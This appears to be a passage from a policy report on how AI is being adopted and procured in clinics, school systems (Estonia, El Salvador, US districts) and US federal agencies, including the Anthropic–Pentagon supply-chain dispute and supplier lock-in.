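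More broadly, Epic argues that hospitals choose their own tools, that outside developers can connect to its software through standard interfaces, and that someone must protect patients from companies that want their medical histories. The last point is strong, because a hospital that let every new AI company read its records would sooner or later expose its patients' information. A tool inside the record system also saves doctors from copying information between programs. But Epic competes with some of the companies it screens, so hospitals have to trust it to apply the same standard to its own products. American law forbids record companies from blocking the exchange of health information without a good reason, such as privacy, and the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. It is less clear that the law entitles a competing tool to an equally good place on the doctor's screen.

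### Utah's staged permission to prescribe

Regulators decide who may use medical AI, even when it is affordable and the technology is ready. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company calls this a first for the United States, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Renewal is easier because a doctor has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the medicine.

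The state limits Nolla's system to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and loosens its supervision in stages.

| Patients | Doctor's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101st to 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

A statistical rule of thumb helps to judge these numbers. If none of n patients suffers a certain harm, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n. A hundred patients without a serious problem would suggest a rate below 3%, and 500 would suggest a rate below 0.6%. Thresholds of 100 and 500 patients seem reasonable for acne creams, since serious harm is rare and a mistake is usually easy to reverse, but they would be too low for a blood thinner. If one prescription in 1,000 caused a dangerous bleed, there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none among the first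 500 patients.

Utah's approach lets a public body decide whether a system can be used and control part of its behaviour, which is more control than most governments have over a general-purpose chatbot. Nolla still sets the price and decides whether the service continues. The approach also favours companies that can afford to negotiate with a state and pay doctors to supervise the early stages. A clinic that built an equally good tool from an open-weight model would still need permission to let it prescribe. Some of that burden is necessary for safety. Regulators could reduce the rest by publishing the test results they require, so that other companies know what they have to achieve.

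### Care where doctors are scarce

King and Nori, in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, argue for Microsoft's work by citing the rising cost of healthcare and the billions of people who struggle to get it. The Penda study gives some support to this hope, because it took place in busy clinics that serve mostly low- and middle-income neighbourhoods. But it tested AI as an aid to trained clinicians, so it doesn't show what would happen to a patient who had only the AI. The median visit also took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes against 13.0. Over 400,000 visits, 3.4 extra minutes add up to almost 23,000 hours, or the working time of about 11 clinicians, in an organisation that employs a little over 100. Some of that time prevented mistakes, but clinics where patients already queue for hours might see fewer of them.

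Cheap models also don't make medical tests cheaper. Running the model cost Microsoft about $0.15 per case in 2025. The tests and visits that MAI-DxO ordered cost $2,396 in its cheapest good configuration, about 16,000 times as much. A rural clinic could easily afford the advice but be unable to follow it because it has no scanner. Neither study tested whether care will split into two tiers, as some fear, with wealthy patients seeing a doctor who uses AI and poor patients getting the AI alone. But these figures suggest that even if everyone had the same model, a divide could arise between people who can get the recommended test and people who can't.

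Commercial steering is also a prediction so far, but MAI-DxO's design shows where it could happen, because whoever runs the system can set a budget for tests. In the 2025 results, accuracy was 79.9% at $2,396 per case and 85.5% at $7,184, so each additional correct diagnosis cost about $85,000. A health insurer might choose the lower budget, and a hospital that earns money from tests might choose the higher one. Both could defend their choice, since extra tests carry risks as well as costs. Patients would want to know who had made the choice but couldn't tell from the diagnosis, so publishing the setting would be a simple remedy.

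The Penda study offers some encouraging evidence on local skill. Over the course of the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first assessment was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians were avoiding mistakes before the tool pointed them out, and several described it as a way to learn. However, the study lasted only eleven weeks, and most of these clinicians had trained and worked without AI. Someone who has always had the tool may learn less, or may stop looking for problems it usually catches. Korom and colleagues did not take the tool away to see how much the clinicians had retained. Penda could find out by hiding the warnings from a few volunteers for a month while experienced colleagues watched for any warnings of danger to patients. This would also show how well its clinics could cope if a supplier switched the model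 off.

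## Education and national contracts for AI tutors

A school's job is to leave pupils able to do things on their own, whereas a clinic can still treat patients well if its staff forget how to do some of the work an AI tool does for them. It therefore matters whether an AI tutor explains a problem or simply solves it, and the supplier decides this unless the customer insists on one or the other. Estonia set conditions before its pupils got access, while El Salvador announced a tutor for a million children before it had settled how to audit or govern it.

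### Explaining and answering

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised and sat an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with books and notes, with "GPT Base" (a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT), or with "GPT Tutor". Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, but GPT Tutor had instructions to give hints and hold back the answer, as well as correct solutions and typical mistakes supplied by teachers.

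| Practised with | Practice score, compared with books and notes | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

A class that would have averaged 60 marks after practising with books would have averaged about 50 after practising with GPT Base. GPT Tutor largely prevented this drop, but its users did no better in the exam than pupils who practised with books. The experiment took place in 2023, and GPT-4 often got the problems wrong. Current models seldom make mistakes in school maths, so their explanations are more reliable, but pupils also have more reason to copy their answers.

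Good evidence on whether AI helps students learn is still scarce. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review, published in November, which found that only 52 of 1,686 papers were studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently.

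Google and the British company Eedi got a more encouraging result in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a randomised trial of LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. The trial involved 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked LearnLM's messages before pupils saw them, and approved 76% with little or no change. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM then solved 66% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils tutored by humans alone. The trial was small, and Google was testing its own product. The result is also weak evidence of how an AI tutor would perform without human supervision.

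In Lima, about 4,500 secondary pupils began using an AI maths tutor and career coach in March 2026. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) reports that the design of the teaching and the tutor's instructions mattered more there than how advanced the model was. A randomised trial is still running. The instructions cost almost nothing to write, but whoever writes them decides how every pupil practises. A company that judges a product by how often people come back may prefer a tutor that gives pupils the answer.

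### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's AI Leap programme (TI-Hüpe) began in February 2025 with support from the president's digital advisers, the education ministry and technology entrepreneurs, including founders of Skype and Wise, according to Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap Initiative*. The ministry had started negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic when it published *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. Google and Microsoft later joined the talks, according to AI Leap's *For whom and when*, and The Innovator reported that the programme had deals with OpenAI and Google by October 2025. Estonia is a small customer, with a language spoken by about a million people, but competition between the four companies gave it some bargaining power.

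Estonia used that power mainly to shape how the chatbot behaves and how pupils' data is used. Researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI to make the pupils' version of ChatGPT respond with questions instead of simply giving answers, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that Estonia also insisted that OpenAI not train its model on pupils' conversations, and that the app recognise signs that a pupil is in trouble and direct them to Estonian support services.

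OpenAI can still learn a lot from the programme. It is taking part in a study of more than 9,000 pupils with the University of Tartu and Stanford, according to a presentation by Visak (2026), who runs the AI Leap foundation. The study should help Estonia find out whether the app works. OpenAI will also learn what kind of tutoring works, which is useful to a company that wants to sell to other countries.

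The state pays half the programme's costs and private donors pay the rest, according to Euronews (2026). The main donors are the telecoms company Telia and two Estonian backers, Skaala and Targa Tuleviku Fond. *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* puts the budget at €3.2 million, rising to €6 million in 2026. Donors' half of the 2026 budget would be €3 million, but Visak listed a little over €1 million in private support by mid-2026, so taxpayers may pay more than half.

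Teachers received premium ChatGPT and Gemini accounts in August 2025, months before pupils got the question-asking app. Visak's May 2026 figures show how many people were using the ChatGPT applications.

| | Invited | Opened an account | Used it that month | Monthly users as a share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 19,674 | 12,417 | 5,705 | 29% |
| Teachers | 5,174 | 3,895 | 2,113 | 41% |

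AI Leap aimed for 80% of invited pupils to open an account and 60% of account holders to use it each month, but it reached about 63% and 46%. Part of the trouble was practical. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) reports that a programme participant who interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers at five schools found wide gaps between the schools, and that at some schools people couldn't create an account.

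The app also has to compete with ordinary chatbots. In early 2024, 90% of Estonian upper secondary pupils had already used AI for learning, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). A pupil who wants an answer without being asked questions can switch from the tutor to a chatbot. Estonia's control over how the tutor behaves therefore affects only pupils who choose to use it or whose teachers require it.

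The programme expanded anyway, with vocational schools joining in the autumn of 2026. Visak told the same teachers' newspaper, in *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026), that younger pupils were already using AI on a massive scale. e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025* had forecast that the programme would reach nearly 58,000 pupils by spring 2027.

The foundation also paid for an independent study, in which ethicists, lawyers and security specialists led by the University of Tartu identified twelve risks. AI Leap published a summary. A foreign supplier could raise its price until the tutor became a burden on the state budget, or its service could fail. The tutor might also pass on values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. A tutor built and hosted in Estonia would reduce these risks, but the experts warned that it might be less capable and less secure.

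### El Salvador and Grok

On 11 December 2025, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring its model Grok to more than 5,000 Salvadoran public schools over two years, with personal tutoring for over a million pupils. The company and the government would develop the system together and produce "new methodologies, datasets, and frameworks" for classrooms around the world. xAI did not state the price, who would own the datasets or keep the pupils' conversations, or how the government could leave the arrangement. It also invited other governments to get in touch.

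A longer announcement, *El Salvador y xAI lanzan el primer modelo educativo del mundo*, said that lessons would follow the national curriculum and that the partners would set rules for governance, auditing and safety. Estonia had settled its conditions before pupils logged in, while El Salvador left much of this work for later. This let the government move faster, and delay also does harm in a country where many children learn very little in school.

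The tutor itself may cost the government nothing. Jen Kha of Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in xAI, said in an interview that El Salvador had put Grok in its schools for free, and Musk shared a post about the interview (Martínez (2026), in *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas*, quotes both). Her remark does not establish how long the offer lasts. The wider school reform costs much more, and in March 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved a $501 million loan towards it, to be paid out as the country makes progress in learning, effective use of technology and school management. The bank's announcement does not mention xAI, and the ministry could presumably meet the technology target with another supplier's tutor.

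Salvadoran law gives outsiders little chance to inspect Grok. The national AI agency cannot demand a model's weights, training data or source code, or order anyone else to audit them, according to PwC's *Disposiciones relativas a la implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnología* (2025). Companies must register systems that decide educational admission or certification, but a tutor that does neither seems to fall outside the rule. The education ministry could still ask for more access in its contract. It could also test the tutor by asking it thousands of questions, which requires no access to trade secrets.

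There was good reason to test Grok. In January Education Week (2026) reported that Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for children, had found that Grok did not effectively identify minors. Children could easily reach features such as a "conspiracy mode". This was the public version, and a school version may be safer. But The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) noted that xAI gave no technical details at the launch. Parents therefore could not know what had changed.

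### The Salvadoran test scores

In September 2026 President Nayib Bukele announced that 1,198 pupils at 171 pilot schools had scored about as well as the average German or Swedish pupil on PISA for Schools, a version of the international PISA test for individual schools. He also said the programme had reached more than 1,000 schools and would reach every public school within 18 months, according to Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*.

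We can learn almost nothing about Grok from this result. The pilot had run for a little over a year, so it began well before the xAI agreement. Pupils took the test in June, so Grok can have contributed for about six months at most. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) reports that the schools also used tools from Kira Learning and a company called I Hate Flying Bugs, and received teacher training, new materials and better internet connections. It also reports that teachers turned up more often.

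Bukele acknowledged that the government had picked pilot schools with adequate buildings, internet access and a willingness to take part, and that the results did not represent the country (Carranza (2026), in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). On average, only seven pupils per school took the test, and Bitcoin News describes them as volunteers.

The size of the gap suggests that selection explains much of it. El Salvador's national reading score in the 2025 PISA test was 366, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026). Germany's score in 2022 was 480. By a common rule of thumb, 20 points is about a year of schooling. If the pilot schools had started at the national average, their pupils would have had to make nearly six years' progress in reading in little more than one year. The national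 score rose by two points between 2022 and 2025.

The expansion offers a cheap way to find out more. The government can't reach every school at once, so it could choose by lottery which schools go next and compare them with those still waiting. It could also give some schools the training and internet connections without the AI tutor. Researchers have run experiments in the country before, including a test of low-tech remote maths lessons in *Remote Tutoring with Low-tech Means to Accelerate Learning* (2022). Testing the parts separately matters because their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects. *Improving Student Outcomes through Adaptive Learning Platforms* (Lopez and Pineda, 2026) found that in the Dominican Republic, software that adapts to each pupil can improve learning at scale, but that adding other measures can cancel out the gains.

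### How a school system gets locked in

A supplier that wants to keep a school system as a customer usually begins with a free or discounted offer, as AI companies have done with government agencies. Teachers then learn the product and build lessons around it. After a year or two, the tutor has a record of what each pupil finds difficult, and a new tutor would have to start without that record. Pupils leave school used to one company's product and may buy it as adults.

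The cost of the AI itself is probably the weakest of these ties. Suppose a million pupils each send 20 messages a day for 175 school days, and the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300 for each message. At the July 2026 price of OpenAI's small Luna model, a year of tutoring would cost about $2.70 per pupil, or $2.7 million in total. With the larger Terra, it would cost about $27 million. El Salvador's whole reform programme costs $1,065 million, according to the Early Warning System's *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, or a little over $200 million a year if spread over five years. If xAI started charging prices like OpenAI's, the government could afford them.

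Retraining teachers may cost more than a year's use of the cheaper model. If each of the 5,174 teachers AI Leap invited needed two days to learn a new system, Estonia would lose about 10,300 working days, worth €1.3 million at €130 a day. A supplier could add that much to its total charges before Estonia would save money by switching.

Schools have seen prices rise after a free period. Google gave schools and universities unlimited online storage for years, then announced in 2021 that it would give each institution a fixed allowance of 100 terabytes. Large universities that had moved their staff's email and files to Google had to delete data, pay for more space or move again. Google's explanation was reasonable, since a few institutions were using far more than the rest, but customers had planned around the old terms. It is too early to say whether the price of AI tutors will rise in the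 same way. The government will learn more when it has to renew xAI's two-year programme, which runs until December 2027.

Estonia's experience suggests that a second contract is not enough to keep a country free to switch suppliers. Its teachers could use both ChatGPT and Gemini, but in a spring 2026 survey of nearly 800 of them, most used ChatGPT and only a third also used Gemini. They may be locked in to ChatGPT, or they may simply prefer it. Changing supplier would disrupt pupils less, because 71% of those invited did not open the app in May.

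A second supplier would also be little help against an order like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June, because OpenAI and Google are both American. An open-weight model on Estonian machines could serve as a reserve, even if it were worse than ChatGPT, as long as it could explain topics such as fractions well enough for a few weeks. The Estonian Language Institute has started to test how well different models handle the country's language and culture, and plans to add school subjects, so the ministry could find out in advance which model would be an adequate replacement. It would also help if schools kept each pupil's learning record themselves, in a format that any tutor could use.

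### Refusing the tutor

Some school authorities have used their power to decide whether AI is allowed in their schools. In September 2026 New York City banned elementary and middle school pupils from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These are the two largest school districts in the United States, so suppliers have a strong commercial reason to meet whatever conditions would end the bans.

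A cautious district can cite the Turkish experiment and the PISA results published the same month. OECD (2026) reported that pupils who said they did not use AI to draft written assignments outperformed those who said they did. This is only a correlation, and weaker pupils may be more likely to ask AI to write for them. Even so, a moratorium, which a district can lift in a day, is easier to reverse than El Salvador's programme in every school.

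But the bans don't apply at home. A pupil with a laptop, a paid subscription and a parent who checks the homework still has a good tutor there. Another may have only a free chatbot on a shared phone, and a third may have nothing. The district also can no longer choose the default tool, so pupils who use AI at home are likely to use the kind that gives answers. Among pupils who used AI often, the OECD found that those who used it to learn and had been taught to judge its output tended to do better than those without such guidance. Schools that ban AI still need to teach that judgement, which doesn't require a chatbot in every lesson.

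New Mexico, by contrast, required pupils from kindergarten to second grade to practise reading with an AI character called Amira. Reason's *Invasion of the robot teachers* (2026) describes parents' objections. The state has been under a court order since 2018 to improve education for its most underserved pupils, and Casap, in *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, argues that blanket bans could deprive such children of early help. A six-year-old who reads aloud to Amira is also doing the work herself, so a rule against AI that writes essays is a poor fit for the program. Still, parents have little control over a product their children must use.

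### Who gains a tutor

The case for cheap tutoring is strongest where the alternative is no help at all. According to Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, PISA 2025 found that in most countries disadvantaged schools report staff shortages more often than advantaged ones. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly offered secondary pupils in Nigeria six weeks of after-school English lessons with Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on GPT-4. The programme raised their test scores by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil above about 62% of the comparison group. The comparison group got no extra lessons, and teachers guided the sessions, so the result reflects the combined effect of the chatbot, the teachers and the extra time.

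Richer families can buy a better model, but that may matter less in school than in research, because last year's cheaper model can already explain how to solve a quadratic equation. An adult who notices that a child has stopped trying is harder to provide cheaply. If ministries use AI tutors to cover for missing teachers, poor pupils could be left with only the software while rich ones also have a teacher. El Salvador's plan does not use AI tutors this way, since it also includes teacher training and money for school improvements.

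Cheap AI also makes it easy to give every pupil the same tutor. NDTV's *El Salvador to use Musk's Grok in public education* reports that more than 1.2 million children attend the country's public schools, and that French authorities were investigating Grok over alleged Holocaust denial. A serious error in a national history tutor could mislead every pupil who asks about the topic, while a teacher who makes the same error misleads a few classes a year.

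Government control would not necessarily solve this. Bukele's government has banned inclusive language in state schools, and a tutor that follows the national curriculum could apply such rules whenever a pupil asks it a question in private. Estonia worries about the opposite problem, that a foreign company's values could displace those of the state. If the ministry in either country published the tutor's answers to a few hundred awkward questions about history, religion and politics, teachers and parents could judge the tutor for themselves. Unlike a textbook, a tutor can change overnight, so the ministry would have to repeat the questions after every update.

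## Public administration, the case of the US federal government

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for other federal agencies, announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would sell their AI to those agencies for about a dollar or less. Six months later President Donald Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, because the company would not let the Defense Department use them for two purposes. By October 2026 the health department was arguing that only Anthropic's Claude could meet its needs. The federal government can regulate its suppliers, blacklist them and take a lot of business elsewhere. If it still comes to depend on one of them, a school system or a group of clinics probably will too.

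### The one-dollar agreements

GSA made the offers through a programme called OneGov. OpenAI was first, offering ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency for a year, according to GSA (2025). The government's earlier price was $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000. Six days after the OpenAI announcement, GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. Later that month, GSA announced an agreement with Google at $0.47 per agency.

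Carahsoft, Anthropic's reseller, advertised a nominal fee of $1, while Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, gives the price as $1 per user. Even at $1 per user, a department of 80,000 people would have paid $80,000, about one official's annual pay.

The cheap year ended at different times for different suppliers. OpenAI's new terms were due to start on 1 October 2026. Anthropic's offer was due to end on 10 August, but extensions moved the end date to 31 October. Google's offer expired on 15 November, and the company extended it again, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). The current terms in the table come from GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that uses the administration's new name for AI, "super intelligence".

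| Supplier | First offer, August 2025 | Terms on 25 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |

Agencies that use ChatGPT or Claude now pay by the token, with no minimum purchase. Suppose a department has 10,000 employees who each ask 20 questions a day, 250 working days a year, and the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each question. At the July 2026 price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, that costs $500,000 a year, or $250,000 after the discount. Subscriptions at the old price of $191 per employee would have cost $1.91 million. Routine use can therefore cost less than it did before OneGov, even without the $1 offer.

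Now suppose that 100 of those employees are programmers who each run AI agents costing $100 a day at list prices. They add $1.25 million a year after the discount, so 1% of the staff account for more than four fifths of the bill. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warned of this effect in August, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). The research firm Gartner says that suppliers do not clearly explain how they count and bill tokens, which makes costs hard to predict.

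GSA says OneGov's AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million employees access to AI. That is a saving of about $400 per employee, roughly twice the old yearly price of ChatGPT Enterprise. The real saving is probably smaller, because agencies are unlikely to have bought subscriptions for everyone at full price.

### What agencies do with it

Most of the documented uses are office work and programming. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its whole workforce access to Claude in December 2025 and uses it for drafting, summaries and data analysis. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, built Claude into an internal chatbot called Elsa. The Defense Department's platform, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov.

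About 500 federal, state and local organisations use Claude, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). In Utah, 34 programmers at ten state agencies tried Anthropic's coding tool for four weeks, and 71% reported saving at least 20 hours, about an eighth of their working time. A federal security team used Claude Mythos to find and repair a flaw that human testers had missed a month earlier. The flaw would have let an attacker take over a critical system. Anthropic chose these examples and the programmers estimated their own savings, so this is better evidence of what agencies use Claude for than of how much it helps.

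### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms under which the department used Claude. The department could use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

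Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what the department typed into Claude, and could not alter a model or switch it off once the department had installed it. Its main power was that it could decline to supply the next version.

In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Congress had written the law on surveillance before AI changed what was possible. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake would do. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

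On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that no supplier would ever have a veto over the military. He gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. As Judge Rita Lin later pointed out, that act is for companies essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling Anthropic a threat to it.

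### Blacklisting a supplier

Amodei refused. On the afternoon of 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it.

Taken literally, Hegseth's ban could have stopped Anthropic from running Claude for anyone. Amazon and Google, which rent compute to Anthropic, also work for the military, and they would have had to stop renting to Anthropic to keep their defence contracts.

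The department still kept negotiating. On 4 March Anthropic received the formal letter declaring it a risk. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the memo justifying the decision, emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying they were "very close". In April the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports cited in the court's order.

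The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Section 3252 of the law on the armed forces lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems when an adversary might sabotage them. Section 4713 of the law on public contracts covers supply-chain risks in federal purchasing more generally.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Suspended the government-wide ban and the section 3252 designation |
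| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Left the section 4713 designation in force for the time being |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Found the ban and the section 3252 designation unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

Judge Lin, in San Francisco, found little evidence for the government's claims. Michael had written that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, and the government largely stopped relying on that argument. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that criticised the government in the press. Lin ruled that punishing Anthropic for its criticism violated the constitutional right to free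 speech, and that the government should have heard the company before acting. But she never required the department to buy Claude, and her March injunction (Lin, 2026) explicitly left it free to switch suppliers.

The appeals court gave the department more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The court found "ample support" for the designation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In April, the same three judges had weighed the harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military purchases (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

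As a result, Anthropic can't sell to the Defense Department, and contractors can't use Claude in their work for the department. Contractors can still use Claude in their other work, and civilian agencies can buy it. After the September ruling Anthropic was considering a further appeal, and the legal fight was still going on in late October. The administration seemed divided. In early September Michael insisted that the designation stood, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the June export order against Anthropic, indicated that the company and Trump were "in tune", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

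### Who should limit what a government does with AI?

The best argument for the Defense Department is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and their representatives can change the law on weapons or surveillance, but voters have no say in a company's terms of use, which a few executives write and can change at any time. This matters more when there are few suppliers. If three companies sell the best models and all three forbid something that Congress allows, they have in effect changed the law.

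For practical reasons, too, a military planner could reasonably refuse to build a system that depends on a supplier's permission. Michael said in a court declaration that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. An officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. The planner's refusal would be reasonable even though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over military operations beyond the two restrictions, and Amodei said the company had never objected to a particular operation.

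Anthropic's side can make the strong reply that "lawful" protects people less than it seems to. The executive branch is the first to decide what the law allows, and it may decide in secret. For years after 2006, the National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' calls from phone companies, with the approval of a secret court. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised this.

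Cheap AI makes this problem worse. A government can already buy data on where millions of people go and what they do online, but it has never had enough analysts to study it all. If a model can read each person's file for a few cents, that limit disappears without any change in the law. Davidson and colleagues make a related point about coups, which have always needed soldiers and officials willing to take part. An AI supplier that refuses certain uses can replace a little of the protection that came from people's ability to refuse.

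This dispute showed that a supplier's terms protect citizens only a little. Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its terms unless someone in the department told it, and it could not stop the department from going elsewhere. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Competition between suppliers protects a government from a private veto, but it also means that one company's refusal does little to protect citizens. A law that applied to every supplier would protect them better, but Congress would have to pass it and someone would have to enforce it.

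Refusing to buy from a company is very different from trying to ruin it, whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges in May that if the government found Claude unsuitable, it could "just not buy it", according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). With the ban on all commercial activity, Hegseth tried to use military contracts to control whom private companies dealt with in their other business. Lin found that Section 3252 gave him no such power. Civil liberties groups with very different politics, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation to the libertarian Cato Institute, supported Anthropic in the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

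The government's best defence is that the military can't work with a supplier it distrusts, and that judges are poorly placed to tell it whom to trust. Trust also matters more with an AI model than with a truck, which inspectors can take apart. This is a good reason to stop using Claude in weapons systems, but a poor one to stop the Treasury from using it to write code. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that even the narrower ruling for the government may make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. If they do become more careful, people will learn less about what their government asks AI companies to do.

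### How an agency comes to depend on a supplier

Trump's order unintentionally tested how easily agencies could give up Claude. The Treasury removed it within a week. HHS announced that it would disable Claude and told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it probably did not yet have a full list of either. The Defense Department gave its offices 180 days to remove it.

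An agency can start to depend on an AI supplier through a purchase too small to prompt debate. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, explained that agencies had wanted to try AI "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Trying a product first is sensible, but agencies also use a lengthy acquisition to compare suppliers and negotiate how they could leave. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that GSA issued a standard AI clause for its contracts only in the autumn of 2026, more than a year after the first $1 offers.

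Next, employees build the tool into their work. HHS is the best documented example. In October 2026, with the $1 offer about to expire, it announced that it would give Anthropic a contract without open competition. In a notice quoted in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), HHS justified this by the need to continue "the existing Claude deployment". Every large AI company sells the services HHS listed, such as chat, drafting and summaries.

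Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, read the notice as an admission that HHS depends on Claude. If switching has become too expensive or too much trouble, she said, the department negotiated badly despite many warnings. HHS can reply that the contract is a stopgap, since it plans to hold a competition and choose several suppliers. It also had evidence that it could switch, because the Food and Drug Administration had begun moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini earlier in the year. But moving one chatbot is much easier than changing a whole department's habits. HHS is probably less dependent on Claude than its notice implies, but it was willing to give up competition, at least for a while, to avoid the disruption of switching.

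An agency has more trouble leaving an AI supplier if it also loses the staff who could manage without one. In March 2025 GSA closed 18F, an in-house team that had helped agencies build and buy software. Cheap AI did not cause the closure, which came five months before the first OneGov offer. That August the federal chief information officer told Nextgov that the administration hoped AI could make up for some of its staff losses. It is plausible, but unproven, that such cuts will deepen agencies' dependence on suppliers. To test a replacement for Claude, an agency needs people who understand both its work and the software. If it has replaced those people with Claude, it has to rely on a supplier for advice about switching.

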